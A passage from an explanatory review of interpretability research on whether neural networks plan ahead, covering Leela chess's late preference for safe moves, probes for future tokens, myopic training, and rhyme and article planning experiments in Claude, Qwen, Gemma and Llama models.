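These tests show that look-ahead still raises the right move's score, but not that it put the move in first place. To test that, the researchers took 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the right move still ranked first at layer 13. Cutting the L12H12 entry removed the move from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 5.8% when they cut the strongest other entry in the same head. Also cutting a similar entry in a layer 13 head raised the figure to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% for the matched control. The 29.9% and 44.4% figures are lower bounds because the information may also travel by other routes.

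Sandmann and colleagues conclude that look-ahead computes the right move and that later processing overrides it. The evidence supports this well for a large minority of the puzzles they tested but is less clear for the rest. In 56% of all the forgotten puzzles, the right move had already dropped from first place before the final layer.

The value head's estimates are another reason for caution. On average, it puts the chance of winning at 21.6% in forgotten puzzles and 63.0% in solved ones. When the network is run on the position after the right move, the average for forgotten puzzles rises to 75.6%. In the mate-in-two position, the estimate rises from 1.4% to 99.8%. The value head therefore detects most of these wins one move later, but misses them when the network has to choose a move.

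Sandmann and colleagues explain this by comparing the value head's estimate with the average value of the positions that the network's moves lead to, weighted by the probability of each move. For forgotten puzzles this average is 23.0%, close to the value head's 21.6%. The value head thus seems to estimate how the game would go if the network chose moves from its own policy. This makes the value and policy heads consistent with each other, but it doesn't show that the network represents the position as winning.

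### A preference for safe play

In 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice, meaning that the solver's material balance drops below its starting level at some point. The network replaces the right move with a quiet one in 68.3% of them. Sandmann and colleagues suspect that the late layers apply a general preference for safe play, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these positions.

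To measure such preferences they used Stockfish 8, an older chess program whose programmers wrote explicit formulas for features such as king safety and threats. For each legal move m, they calculated how much it changes the score for a feature, Δc(m), and then averaged over the probabilities p(m) at a given layer:

preference = Σ p(m) Δc(m).

Suppose a layer gives a 75% probability to a move that improves the king's safety by 40 points and 25% to one that worsens it by 20. The layer's preference for king safety is then 0.75 × 40 − 0.25 × 20 = 25 points. Across 10,000 positions from ordinary computer games, the early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. The late layers gave more weight to moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

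The researchers then steered against this preference. They calculated which change in the activations would most increase the full network's preference for a feature, averaged it over many ordinary positions, and added or subtracted the resulting vector on all 64 squares. The best setting, applied at layer 13, reduced the weight on countering the opponent's threats. This was a strong intervention because the subtracted vector was half as long as a typical activation vector.

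It raised the share of general puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. Random vectors did much worse, even when the researchers chose the best strength for each in the same way. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the larger set of forgotten puzzles, which the researchers had not used to choose the setting.

The steering might also help because puzzles reward bold moves far more often than ordinary games do. Any push towards boldness should then help, whether or not the network had found the answer earlier. With steering, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved, so steering does more than restore answers the network had found and then dropped.

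Two further results favour the safety explanation. Features that mark captures, checks and sacrifices tended to steer better, but three of the four safety features worked better than this relationship predicts. The fourth, the safety of the player's own king, worked only slightly better than predicted. Steering at layer 2 towards exposing the opponent's king also recovered 240 forgotten puzzles. In these, the middle layers behaved much as before, and about three quarters of the right move's gain in log-odds came in the final layer. This suggests that the steering mostly weakened whatever normally lowers the move's score there.

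### What training would have rewarded

The tree search that the policy head learns to copy almost always picks the right move in these puzzles, so accurate copying would not explain why the network plays the quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search on every forgotten puzzle, with the settings that had generated the network's training data. On average, the search put 93.1% of its weight on the right move, and it ranked that move first in 99.4% of the puzzles. Training on these positions would have rewarded the right move, but they probably never came up.

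The final layer also makes it harder for the complete engine to find these moves. Leela's search gives each move a bonus proportional to the probability the policy head assigns it, so the search takes longer to explore a move with a low probability. The researchers compared the normal engine with one that took its move probabilities from layer 13. The table shows how many forgotten puzzles each version solved, by the number of positions the search could examine.

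| Positions searched | Normal engine | Probabilities from layer 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The first row is zero by definition, because with one position the engine plays the policy head's top move. The final layer helps on the solved puzzles. Without it, the engine finds only 76.7% of the right moves with one position, though it finds 98.6% with eight. The final layer also adds almost 600 Elo points in the tournament. Together, these results suggest that the late preference for safety is part of what makes the network good at ordinary chess.

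### Look-ahead that doesn't decide the move

Nobody has traced how the network implements this preference. Sandmann and colleagues found a direction that weakens it, but not the heads or weights that produce it, and they ran their causal tests on only one network. Stockfish's formulas are also human-made approximations that describe a position after a single move, and the network may use features that don't match them. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that the early layers of another chess transformer match human concepts with up to 85% accuracy and that deeper layers drift away from them. Human concepts may therefore describe the network least well in its late layers, where the safety preference appears.

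Even so, the results show that finding look-ahead or search in a network isn't enough to predict what it will do. A researcher who knew only about the important squares and the attention entry would have expected Leela to play the right move in about 4,800 of the puzzles that passed the patching test, and been wrong every time. An effect on log-odds shows that the network uses some information, but other influences may still decide the move. Selection is therefore the one of the five criteria for search that most needs its own test.

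A wrong answer also doesn't show that a network failed to look ahead. Leela may have looked ahead in some of the composed chess problems it failed, which weakens one part of p.b.'s argument from those problems. The argument from the value head still stands, because the value head also misses most of the wins in the forgotten puzzles.

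## Reading future words from a language model

A language model writes one token at a time, but the right token often depends on words that come later. The model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun, and a line of verse has to lead up to its rhyme. A model could represent the later word in advance, or it could write whatever fits so far and adapt as it goes. Training allows for both. It scores each next-token prediction separately, which seems to favor computation that helps only with the next token, but attention lets later positions use activations from earlier ones, so training can also shape those activations to help predict later tokens.

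### Four tokens from one vector

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the activations at a single token reveal tokens beyond the next one. The researchers used GPT-J-6B, a language model with 28 layers. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model writes "New York City". The researchers took the vector for "in" at one layer and tried to predict "New", "York" and "City" from it.

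They first trained linear probes. They then transplanted the vector into a run on an unrelated phrase, such as a request to be told more about something, to see whether the model would continue as it had in the original text. Finally, they replaced the phrase with a learned prompt, made of ten vectors trained to draw out the information. The table gives the accuracy for the token after next. The figures for the probes and the ordinary phrases are averages calculated from their layer 14 results. The baseline is a bigram model, which predicts each token from the one before it.

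| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Bigram model | 20.1% |
| Linear probe | about 25% |
| Transplant into an ordinary phrase | about 20% |
| Transplant into a learned prompt | over 48% |

The last figure is the one usually quoted, but it is the hardest to interpret. The transplanted vector passes through the model's remaining layers, and the model also receives the actual tokens in between. When the model predicts "York", it therefore already has the token "New", and the vector may encode only that the text is about the location of Madison Square Garden. The linear probes get no such help, and they beat the bigram model by only about five percentage points.

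Accuracy also rose with the model's confidence in its prediction. The learned prompt found the right token 26% of the time when confidence was below 30%, and 95% of the time when it was above 90%. Future tokens are thus easiest to read where the text is most predictable. Accuracy was similar or slightly lower on names that span several tokens, so famous names alone don't explain this pattern.

Pal and colleagues looked at most three tokens beyond the next one. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained linear probes on ordinary text to predict tokens at various distances. Accuracy fell steadily with distance. At eight tokens ahead, no layer of the three models tested gave probes that beat a baseline using only token frequencies. A better probe might reach further, but on ordinary text the models' activations don't seem to contain much information about specific words that far in advance.

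### Preparation or by-product

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) describes two possible reasons why future tokens can be read from a language model, called pre-caching and breadcrumbs. In pre-caching, the model computes something at the present token because it will be useful later, even if it is useless now. With breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps with the present token, and this happens to help with later ones too.

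They separated the two by changing the training. Let ℓⱼ be the error at position j. In ordinary training, the weights change partly because of how the computation at an earlier position i affects ℓⱼ. Adding up all these effects gives

Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ (effect of the computation at i on ℓⱼ).

Myopic training keeps only the terms with i = j. Later positions can still read the earlier activations, but training no longer adjusts the earlier computation to reduce their errors. Any benefit they get from those activations must therefore come from breadcrumbs. The *myopia gap*, the difference in error between a myopic model and an ordinary one, measures how much pre-caching contributes.

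Wu and colleagues first built a task that calls for pre-caching. At each position, the network receives a random number x. Its target is usually x, but with probability p it is the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. Computing ten sines at once is hard for a small network, so it helps to compute one at each position and store it. The ordinary two-layer network did this. With p = 0.3, its error on their scale was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for the myopic network and 1.26 for a program that always outputs zero. The ordinary network still did far better than the myopic one when p was 0.01, even though each sine then had about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of never being needed.

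The gap was small on natural language, where the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2 was trained both ways on 4.6 million short texts. The error here is the average of −ln(probability of the right token), so the last column converts it back to a typical probability.

| Model | Error | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 | 3.8% |
| Myopic | 3.40 | 3.3% |
| No access to earlier activations | 5.33 | 0.5% |

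The myopic model keeps about 94% of the benefit of seeing earlier text. It does better than the ordinary model at the start of a passage, where there is little earlier text to use, and worse after that. The researchers also trained a model that took its past activations from the finished ordinary model and only had to predict the present token. Its error was 3.26, so the ordinary model loses very little accuracy on the present token by also computing information for later ones.

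In a second family of models, Pythia, pre-caching became more important as size increased, up to 2.8 billion weights. This comparison is harder to interpret because both versions started from models that had already had ordinary training. The largest model tested is also very small by current standards, so the results are weak evidence of how much pre-caching today's models do.

A small myopia gap is not evidence against planning. If a model represents "accountant" before writing "an", that representation helps it choose "an", so myopic training would reward it and Wu and colleagues' method would count it as breadcrumbs. A model can also pre-cache without planning. The network that stores sines does so for a sum it may never have to compute, and nothing in it represents a future output.

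### Properties of a whole answer

A model might settle the general shape of an answer without settling its words. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained probes on the activations for a prompt, before the model had written anything, to predict six properties of the answer:

- its length in tokens
- the number of steps in a solution to a maths problem
- which animal would appear in the next sentence of a story
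- which option the model would choose after first explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer to a hard question would be correct
- whether its verdict on a statement would match the truth

The experiments covered four models with 7 or 8 billion weights, each with and without training to follow instructions. The probes for the four properties with fixed categories beat random guessing in all of them. Predictions of length and number of steps correlated strongly with the real values in the instruction-trained models and more weakly in the others. Probes trained on one set of prompts also worked on another, though less well. In a separate test, the probes predicted answer length much better than the models did when asked to estimate it.

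Dong and colleagues conclude that the models plan at least part of the answer as soon as they have read the prompt. However, much about the answer can be predicted from the prompt alone. Harder maths problems need more steps in every collection of problems, so a probe that detects difficulty would also carry over from one collection to another. One of their multiple-choice questions asks where Sammy might go to be where the people are, and the options include "populated areas", so anyone who reads the question can predict the model's choice. The probe may be detecting an answer that the model has worked out early, or only information about the question.

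The researchers also had the models always write the most probable token, so the prompt fully determined the answer, and a powerful enough probe could predict every word by imitating the model. Their probe had one hidden layer and improved little beyond 8 to 32 units, depending on the property. A probe that small can't imitate the model, but it could probably still estimate a problem's difficulty from a rich description of it.

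They offer one argument against this kind of explanation, which is that the probes do worse in the earliest layers. This suggests that the information comes from the model's computation and not just from the words of the prompt. But recognising a hard problem also takes computation, so the argument doesn't rule out this kind of explanation.

For two of the properties, the probes did well at the start of the answer, worse in the middle and better again towards the end. Dong and colleagues suggest that the model first outlines the answer, then works mainly on local wording, and finally has enough context for the outcome to be clear. A simpler explanation for the dip is that they trained the probes on the prompt's activations. Activations in the middle of an answer may store the same information in a different format.

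### Predictable without a plan

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that results of this kind cannot establish planning. Their counterexample is a model that continues the sequence 0, 2, 4, 6. A probe on its activations at 6 could probably predict that 12 will appear three tokens later. But the model only has to add two each time, and 12 plays no part in its choice of 8. If the activations represent the number 6 in a simple way, a linear probe can compute 6 + 6 itself, even though the model has not planned 12.

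A model that always writes the same token is a simpler example, since a probe will predict its future perfectly. The mutual information used by Ustaomeroglu and colleagues handles this case, because a future that never varies has no uncertainty to reduce, so its mutual information with the activations is zero. But it doesn't handle the model that only adds two. If that model's sequences start from one of eight equally likely even numbers, the activations and the later numbers can share three bits of information.

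A model may represent a word explicitly without going on to write it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) uses the Jacobian lens to find what it calls the J-space, the representations that a model is poised to put into words. These can include the intermediate steps of silent reasoning. In an example from Anthropic's summary of the research, its model Claude uses a representation of "France" to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. Claude could then write "Paris" without mentioning France. According to the summary, Claude still interacted normally when researchers blocked the J-space, though it lost what they call higher-order cognitive functions. Most fluent writing apparently doesn't depend on the J-space.

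### Controls for predictable text

The studies use several controls, which rule out different things.

| Control | What it helps rule out | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Token frequencies or a bigram model | guessing common words and phrases | Pal and colleagues; Ma and Rui |
| Ordinary text at a similar distance | a general tendency of activations to reveal the future | Ma and Rui |
| Later positions in the same text | predictability of the text alone | Ma and Rui |
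| Myopic training | preparation for later tokens | Wu and colleagues |
| Replacing activations | information the model doesn't use | Ma and Rui; Hanna and Ameisen |

A more direct control for Dong and colleagues' results would be to train a probe on one model's activations to predict another model's answers. If Llama's activations predicted the length of Qwen's answers as accurately as the length of Llama's own, the probe would have detected a property of the question. Prompts that the two models answer differently would be the most informative.

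Ma and Rui's comparison of positions is the best of the controls that don't involve an intervention. They had models complete rhyming couplets and trained probes to predict the last word of the second line. The probes did much better at the line break, about eight tokens before the rhyme, than probes at that distance in ordinary text. They did worse once the model had started the second line. Predictability could explain the advantage over ordinary text, because a first line that ends in "fright" leaves few options for the rhyme. It cannot explain the drop after the line break, because a reader who has seen more of the couplet should find the rhyme no harder to guess. The models must store information about the rhyme at the line break in a form that is easier to read. In the Gemma-3 family, the largest difference in accuracy between the line break and the next token was 11 percentage points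 for the smallest model and 38 for the largest. Small Qwen and Llama models showed no clear difference.

This still may not be a plan. Ma and Rui point out that attention could have copied the sound of "fright" to the line break without anything later using it. They replaced the activations there and found that only the largest Gemma-3 model relied on them to choose its rhyme.

Hanna and Ameisen ran a similar check on Dong and colleagues' story task. In the same Llama model, their probes predicted which of four animals would appear with an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7, compared with about 0.25 for guessing. They then replaced the activations at the prompt's last token, in every layer, with those from a prompt that led to a different animal. The model switched to the other prompt's animal in under 10% of cases, and in most cases the animal didn't change, so the activations that the probes used to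 predict the animal had little effect on the model's choice.

The model may have settled on the animal elsewhere, since it could still read the rest of the original prompt. Hanna and Ameisen doubt that the model plans here, because the words before the animal hardly narrow down which animal it will be. One continuation introduces "a small, curious fox", but many other animals could be small and curious.

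## Changing the word a language model is writing towards

If a language model selects the last word of a line in advance, changing that word in its activations should also change the words that lead up to it. Replacing activations in Dong and colleagues' story task rarely changed the animal. Experiments on rhyme have had more success, because a rhyme has to fit a sound the model has already read.

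### Rabbit and habit

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known of these experiments, which Anthropic ran on its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers gave the model the first line of a couplet, in which a man sees a carrot and has to "grab it". The model's most likely second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers expected the model to improvise, writing whatever suited the topic and choosing a rhyme only when it reached the last word. To check, they drew an attribution graph using a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, each of which can contribute to every later layer.

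Many of the important features in the graph were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. There, features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". These supported features near the end of the second line that raised the score of "rabbit".

The graph describes a replacement network, so Lindsey and colleagues then intervened in Claude itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model still began the next line with "His hunger was" but ended it with "a powerful habit". They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, for example, it wrote one line ending in "verdant green" and another ending in "a lone white rabbit".

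Neither ending rhymes with "light", so the injected word overrode the rhyme. One line presented as a success ends in "hare", which suggests the feature represents the animal as much as the word.

The model also prepares for the last word. In the attribution graph for "like", the "rabbit" features support features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". Suppressing "rabbit" replaced the comparison with a phrase that leads to "habit". This is much stronger evidence than predicting "rabbit" with a probe, because it shows that the represented word influences the words before it.

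It is less clear how often the model plans words in advance. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed some, or the model may not always plan. Lindsey and colleagues also say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they present are successes.

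### Two words active at once

Two candidates, "rabbit" and "habit", are certainly present at the line break, and "habit" can replace "rabbit" when "rabbit" is suppressed. This doesn't show that the model compares them, though Lindsey and colleagues describe Claude as considering several possibilities for what it will say.

The sound of "it" might activate every word that rhymes with it, and "carrot" might activate "rabbit" further. The more active word would then have more influence on the line, even if the model had never computed how a line could lead to either word. An image classifier would behave similarly, since removing its top label moves the second-ranked label to the top. The same doubt applies to the path-finding networks that Ustaomeroglu and colleagues studied, which retained information about a correct path they didn't take.

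In the Sokoban network, researchers cut the connections through which two routes suppressed each other, and both routes stayed active. Nobody has reported a similar test for "rabbit" and "habit", so we don't know whether the two words compete directly.

The model may also choose between "rabbit" and "habit" after the line break. Once it has written "His hunger was", the "rabbit" features favour "like", while "habit" fits better after "a". Either word largely settles the ending, so the model could keep both candidates until then and let its ordinary choice of the next token decide. An experimenter could test this by forcing the model to write "a" without intervening on its features. If it then usually ended the line with "habit", it would seem to have had both options available at the line break without having chosen one.

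### Two definitions of planning

Hanna and Ameisen turned the two effects seen in Claude into a definition. Suppose a model has read n tokens. It engages in latent planning if it has a representation of some word t that meets two conditions:

- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to write t at position n + k, where k > 1.
- **Backward planning:** it also causes the model to write a context that licenses t, meaning one in which t fits.

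In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model might represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and that representation might cause it to write "Austin" later. This would be forward planning only. The model would write "is" whatever the capital was, so the representation wouldn't affect the word before "Austin".

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, define planning through individual features. Let yₙ be the token that the model is about to write, yₘ a later token, and w the direction that a feature adds to the activations. The feature must encode the future token, which means that passing w through the output layer puts yₘ among the highest-scoring tokens. It must also have what they call precursor influence. If an experimenter subtracts αw at an earlier position and lets the model write on from there, three things have to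 happen:

1. The next token, yₙ, changes.
2. At least one token between yₙ and yₘ changes.
3. yₘ disappears from the output.

If a feature encodes yₘ but affects the output only just before the model writes yₘ, they call that improvisation.

The two definitions can give different results for the same sentence. Suppose a model completes "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", and an "accountant" feature caused it to write "an". Hanna and Ameisen would count this as planning. The other definition, taken literally, rules it out because there is no token between "an" and "accountant" that could change.

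Suppressing the feature might change the model's output from "a trained accountant" to "an auditor". All three changes would then have happened, so the case would meet Nainani and colleagues' definition. But "a trained" fits a nurse or a pilot just as well, so the feature may not have made the context more suitable for "accountant".

| Ending | Hanna and Ameisen | Nainani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
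| an accountant | planning, if the feature causes "an" | not planning, as no token lies in between |
| a trained accountant | not planning, unless "a trained" helps | planning, if suppression gives "an auditor" |

Hanna and Ameisen's definition is closer to the idea of writing towards a word, because the earlier words have to help set up that word, not merely change. It is also harder to apply, because researchers have to measure how well a context suits a word.

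### Choosing an article in time

Hanna and Ameisen tested their definition on Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. In their main task, the model reads a description of a profession or an object and has to write the correct article before naming it. Of their 458 descriptions, 353 require "a" and 105 require "an".

The two smallest models always wrote "a". Larger models did steadily better on the "an" cases, and the 14-billion-weight model got over 80% of them right. In a similar task, where some animals leave and the model has to say how many remain, smaller models could do the subtraction but didn't use the result in time to choose the verb, so they wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

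The researchers then looked for features that were active before the article and represented the coming noun. Setting these features to zero made successful models less likely to write "an". Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely in cases the models had got wrong, including in the 4- and 8-billion-weight models. Multiplying random features didn't help. Neither change had much effect when "a" was correct, probably because "a" is the default and the model needs to represent the noun only when "an" is correct.

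An "accountant" feature might raise the score of "an" directly, because the two often occur together. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features but held all the others fixed. The effects became much smaller, and boosting the planning features now hurt as often as it helped. The planning features therefore seem to work largely through other features that promote the right article.

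Another objection is that the model may treat "an accountant" as one long word, in which case writing "an" is just starting that word. Hanna and Ameisen reply that they found the same kind of planning in "there is 1 dog left", which the model is much less likely to treat as a single unit. Even so, the plans in these tasks are about as short as possible, because the planned word comes immediately after the word it influences.

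In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) studied the articles "a" and "an" without transcoders. They tested 23 Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 32 billion weights. For 20 pairs of nouns, such as "eye" and "heart", they wrote questions that lead to one noun or the other, then built steering vectors from the activations at the question mark.

Steering changed the answers in all 23 models and shifted the articles in the right direction, even in the smallest. This doesn't contradict the Qwen results, since a small shift towards "an" is much easier to produce than the right article most of the time. The steering vector may also do more than replace one noun with another. Questions about eyes and hearts lead to different articles as well as different nouns, so the difference between their activations could directly make "a" or "an" more likely. Unlike Hanna and Ameisen's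 experiment, Maar and colleagues' doesn't separate this direct effect from the effect of changing the noun.

### Planning one token and improvising the next

Nainani and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion weights, the carrot couplet that Lindsey and colleagues had used. The model answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes, but no feature met their definition of planning. The features that promoted "habit" had an effect only at the last word. Other features responded to sounds or to compulsion, as in "had to grab", and together they seem to have produced the rhyme at that point.

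The same model does sometimes plan when it writes code. Nainani and colleagues took 60 short programming tasks that the model's instruction-tuned version could solve. Testing every feature at every position would take about four million tests per prompt, so they applied their definition of planning only to the 20,000 to 30,000 feature-position pairs that mattered most to the next token.

One task is to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each pair. In Python, this requires an added instruction that includes the index 1, because counting starts from 0. When the model is about to write the comma that introduces this instruction, a feature for "1" is already active. Suppressing this feature makes the model close the bracket instead, so the program never refers to the second item and fails its test.

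Another example is less convincing. The model computes a tetrahedral number with the formula n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6, and Nainani and colleagues trace the plan for the "2" back to a feature in the lowest layer at the word "find". If that word comes from an instruction to find the nth tetrahedral number, the model had not yet read what it was supposed to find. Suppressing the feature did make the model switch to a different, incorrect program, but the intervention may have disturbed something other than a plan. The researchers exclude cases where the output turns to nonsense or the future word already appears in the prompt, but not cases where the intervention leads to a coherent but different program.

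Across the tasks, the model switched between planning and improvisation, sometimes from one token to the next. The version without instruction tuning solved the improvised tasks consistently but did worse on those that involved planning. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning refines planning that the model could already do. Another possible explanation is that the planning tasks are harder. The researchers had also kept only tasks that the tuned version could solve, so any difference between the versions had to favour the tuned one.

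### Rewriting the second line

For the rhyme experiments, Maar and colleagues chose ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ight". They built steering vectors from 85 first lines per family and added them at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break. Without steering, Gemma 2 9B followed a first line ending in "a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it towards "-ight", the second half became "bathed in a golden light".

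When steered at the better of the two positions, most models reached the new rhyme about as often as they normally reached the original one. The clear exceptions were two models without instruction tuning, from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families.

Maar and colleagues also tested whether the model writes the rest of the line to lead up to the rhyme, which changing the rhyme doesn't show by itself. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. If the model had written the line towards a rhyme in "-ick", it should complete "And stood for years, enduring every" with "trick" more often than chance, even though there is no longer a first line to rhyme with.

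All 23 models did better than chance. This could be partly because both lines of a couplet share a topic, and some topics suit some rhymes. But the shared topic is not the whole explanation, because lines written under steering led to the new rhyme at close to the normal rate even though the first line still suited the old one. Another possible explanation is that a model keeps writing until a rhyming word happens to fit, then ends the line there. It would then write lines that prepare well for their last words without having chosen any ending in advance.

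Hanna and Ameisen reached a more negative conclusion for Qwen-3. They collected 985 first lines, and the 14-billion-weight model found a full rhyme for about 60% of them. To change the rhyme, they multiplied the original rhyme's features by −3 at the end of the first line and added another rhyme's features at seven times their usual strength. The larger models then used the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases, and other words in the line changed too.

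To test whether those other changes helped, they removed the last word from both the original line and the rewritten one, then had the model complete each under steering towards the new rhyme. It reached that rhyme about equally often from both. Without steering, the model still completed the rewritten line with the original rhyme almost 60% of the time. They conclude that the models plan forward, because the features at the end of the first line control the rhyme, but show no strong backward planning.

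Both studies can be right. In Maar and colleagues' test, the incomplete second line is the model's only clue to the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen leave the first line in place and, in their main comparison, also keep steering, which may hide a small advantage in the rewritten line. The second line probably contains a little preparation for the rhyme that the model doesn't much need.

Most of that preparation seems to happen late. In the larger Qwen models, certain features detect that a line is almost over and make the model attend to the end of the first line to retrieve the sound it has to match. Maar and colleagues found something similar in Gemma 2 9B, where two attention heads read from the end of the first line throughout the second line but usually affect the output only near the end of the second line. Replacing these heads' output with their output under steering reproduced 59% to 93%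 of the steering effect in four couplets.

A small minority of Qwen couplets also contain features for a specific word, such as "night", that are active before the model writes "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen added these features while the models were continuing children's stories. Few stories stayed coherent and included the word, but in those that did, the larger models more often wrote a whole phrase to fit it. If the Qwen models write towards a word, they seem to start only a few words before it.

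### From the last word to the line break

In Claude, the planned words are active at the line break. Ma and Rui's probes had found information about the rhyme there in several open models, and they then used patching to test which models rely on it. They used pairs of first lines that differ only in a near-synonym, such as "a sudden sense of fright" and "a sudden sense of fear". They ran a model on the first version, patched in activations from the second at one position, and counted how often the model's next line rhymed with "fear". In one case, that line ended with "someone would appear".

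The table shows the results of patching all layers at once, for five pairs of lines with 20 samples each.

| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Of the 14 models tested, only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. The others, including every Qwen3 and Llama-3 model, kept using the last word of the first line to determine the rhyme.

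Patching one layer at a time shows where in Gemma-3-27B the effect moves from the last word to the line break. Patching the last word works well in the early layers but loses most of its effect around layer 30 of 62. Patching the line break becomes effective at about the same depth and reaches 63% at layer 33. Ma and Rui call this a handoff. The 63% is an average over only five pairs, with results from 40% to 90%, but all five show the handoff.

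Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carry most of the information. When Ma and Rui changed only what these heads read from the last word, the model used the new rhyme 57% of the time, which was 90% of the effect of replacing everything at the line break in the best layer. Making the same change to random heads, or to heads that attend to the comma, had no effect.

The heads may just be copying the rhyme sound of "fear" from one token to the next, which involves no more planning than leaving it where it was. Ma and Rui count any line with the right rhyme as a success, whatever its last word, so their experiment doesn't show that Gemma has chosen "appear" by the time it reaches the line break. In Claude, by contrast, Lindsey and colleagues found features for particular words at the line break.

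Steering experiments by Maar and colleagues agree with Ma and Rui's findings on Gemma-3-27B, but they also show a strong effect at the line break in Gemma 2 9B, an older model that Ma and Rui didn't test. Model size alone can't explain where a model keeps the rhyme, because a 9-billion-weight Gemma uses the line break and a 70-billion-weight Llama doesn't.

### Why Claude seems different

Jacopin (2026, *Planning or Improvisation?*) tried to reproduce the position experiment from the Claude study. Lindsey and colleagues had suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected "green" at each token in turn, and found an effect only at the line break. Jacopin ran much the same experiment on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights. Again the intervention worked at only one position, but this was nearly always the last token of the prompt, directly before the rhyme. Intervening at the line break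 did not affect the rhyme.

Jacopin claimed a successful replication in an earlier paper, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026). A revised version withdraws part of that claim, because one would also expect a model that improvises to show an effect right before the rhyme.

Part of the difference comes from how the features were chosen. Lindsey and colleagues started from a finished line and traced back to the features that had caused its last word. Jacopin searched for features whose output resembles a rhyming word, which tends to find features that make the model write that word immediately. In a further test, where the models had a whole line to write, these features had that effect in 703 of 720 samples. The word injected at the line break became the first word of the new line, and the rhyme stayed the same.

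The choice of features can't be the whole explanation, though. Jacopin also ran a test that doesn't depend on a transcoder, replacing all the activations at the line break, in every layer, with those from a poem that needed a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. These small models therefore probably don't use the line break for rhymes, which agrees with Ma and Rui's results.

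The remaining conflict is smaller than it looks, because the experiments change different things. Lindsey and colleagues' position test, on one poem, adds and removes features for particular words. Ma and Rui replace everything the model has stored at a token, including the sound of the word it has to rhyme with. Claude also takes the sound from the end of the first line, because the features on "it" activate "rabbit" and "habit". Replacing those earlier features would presumably change its rhyme too. Claude differs in that it turns the sound into candidate words before starting the second line.

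The studies also disagree about how large a model has to be, mostly because they require different things of it.

| Test | Models that passed |
|---|---|
| Writes "an" when needed (Hanna and Ameisen) | Qwen-3 14B, with partial success at 4B and 8B |
| Article shifts with the steered answer (Maar and colleagues) | all, from 1B |
| Rhyme changes after steering its features at the end of the first line (Hanna and Ameisen) | Qwen-3 8B and 14B |
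| Rhyme changes after steering at the last word (Maar and colleagues) | all, from 1B, some weakly |
| Rhyme changes strongly after steering at the line break (Maar and colleagues) | Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B |
| Rhyme changes after patching the line break (Ma and Rui) | Gemma-3-27B |
| Rhyme changes after patching the line break (Jacopin) | none, up to 2.6B |

Within a family, larger models usually do better. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that backward planning is hard to learn, so models acquire it only after easier ways of reducing their errors run out. Ordinary training also penalizes a lack of planning only slightly. If a model predicts "a" where the text has "an", it loses some accuracy on that token, but it then receives the correct "an" and can continue as if it had planned. Models that train on their own output have to continue from their mistakes, so reinforcement learning may encourage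 planning more, though none of these experiments tests that. All of the open models are small or fairly old by current standards, and Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from October 2024, so the results may understate what newer models do.

### A goal word without a known comparison

In these experiments, the model has to work backward from a given ending to find words that could lead to it, much as the tree-climbing transformer worked up from the goal.

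| Study | Future steps | Consequences | Several candidates | Scores | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | used | used, for the words before the rhyme | present, two words | not tested | suggested |
| Hanna and Ameisen | used | used for articles, weak for rhymes | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Nainani and colleagues | used, for some tokens | suggested | not tested | not tested | not tested |
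| Maar and colleagues | used | suggested | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Ma and Rui | used, as a sound to match | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |

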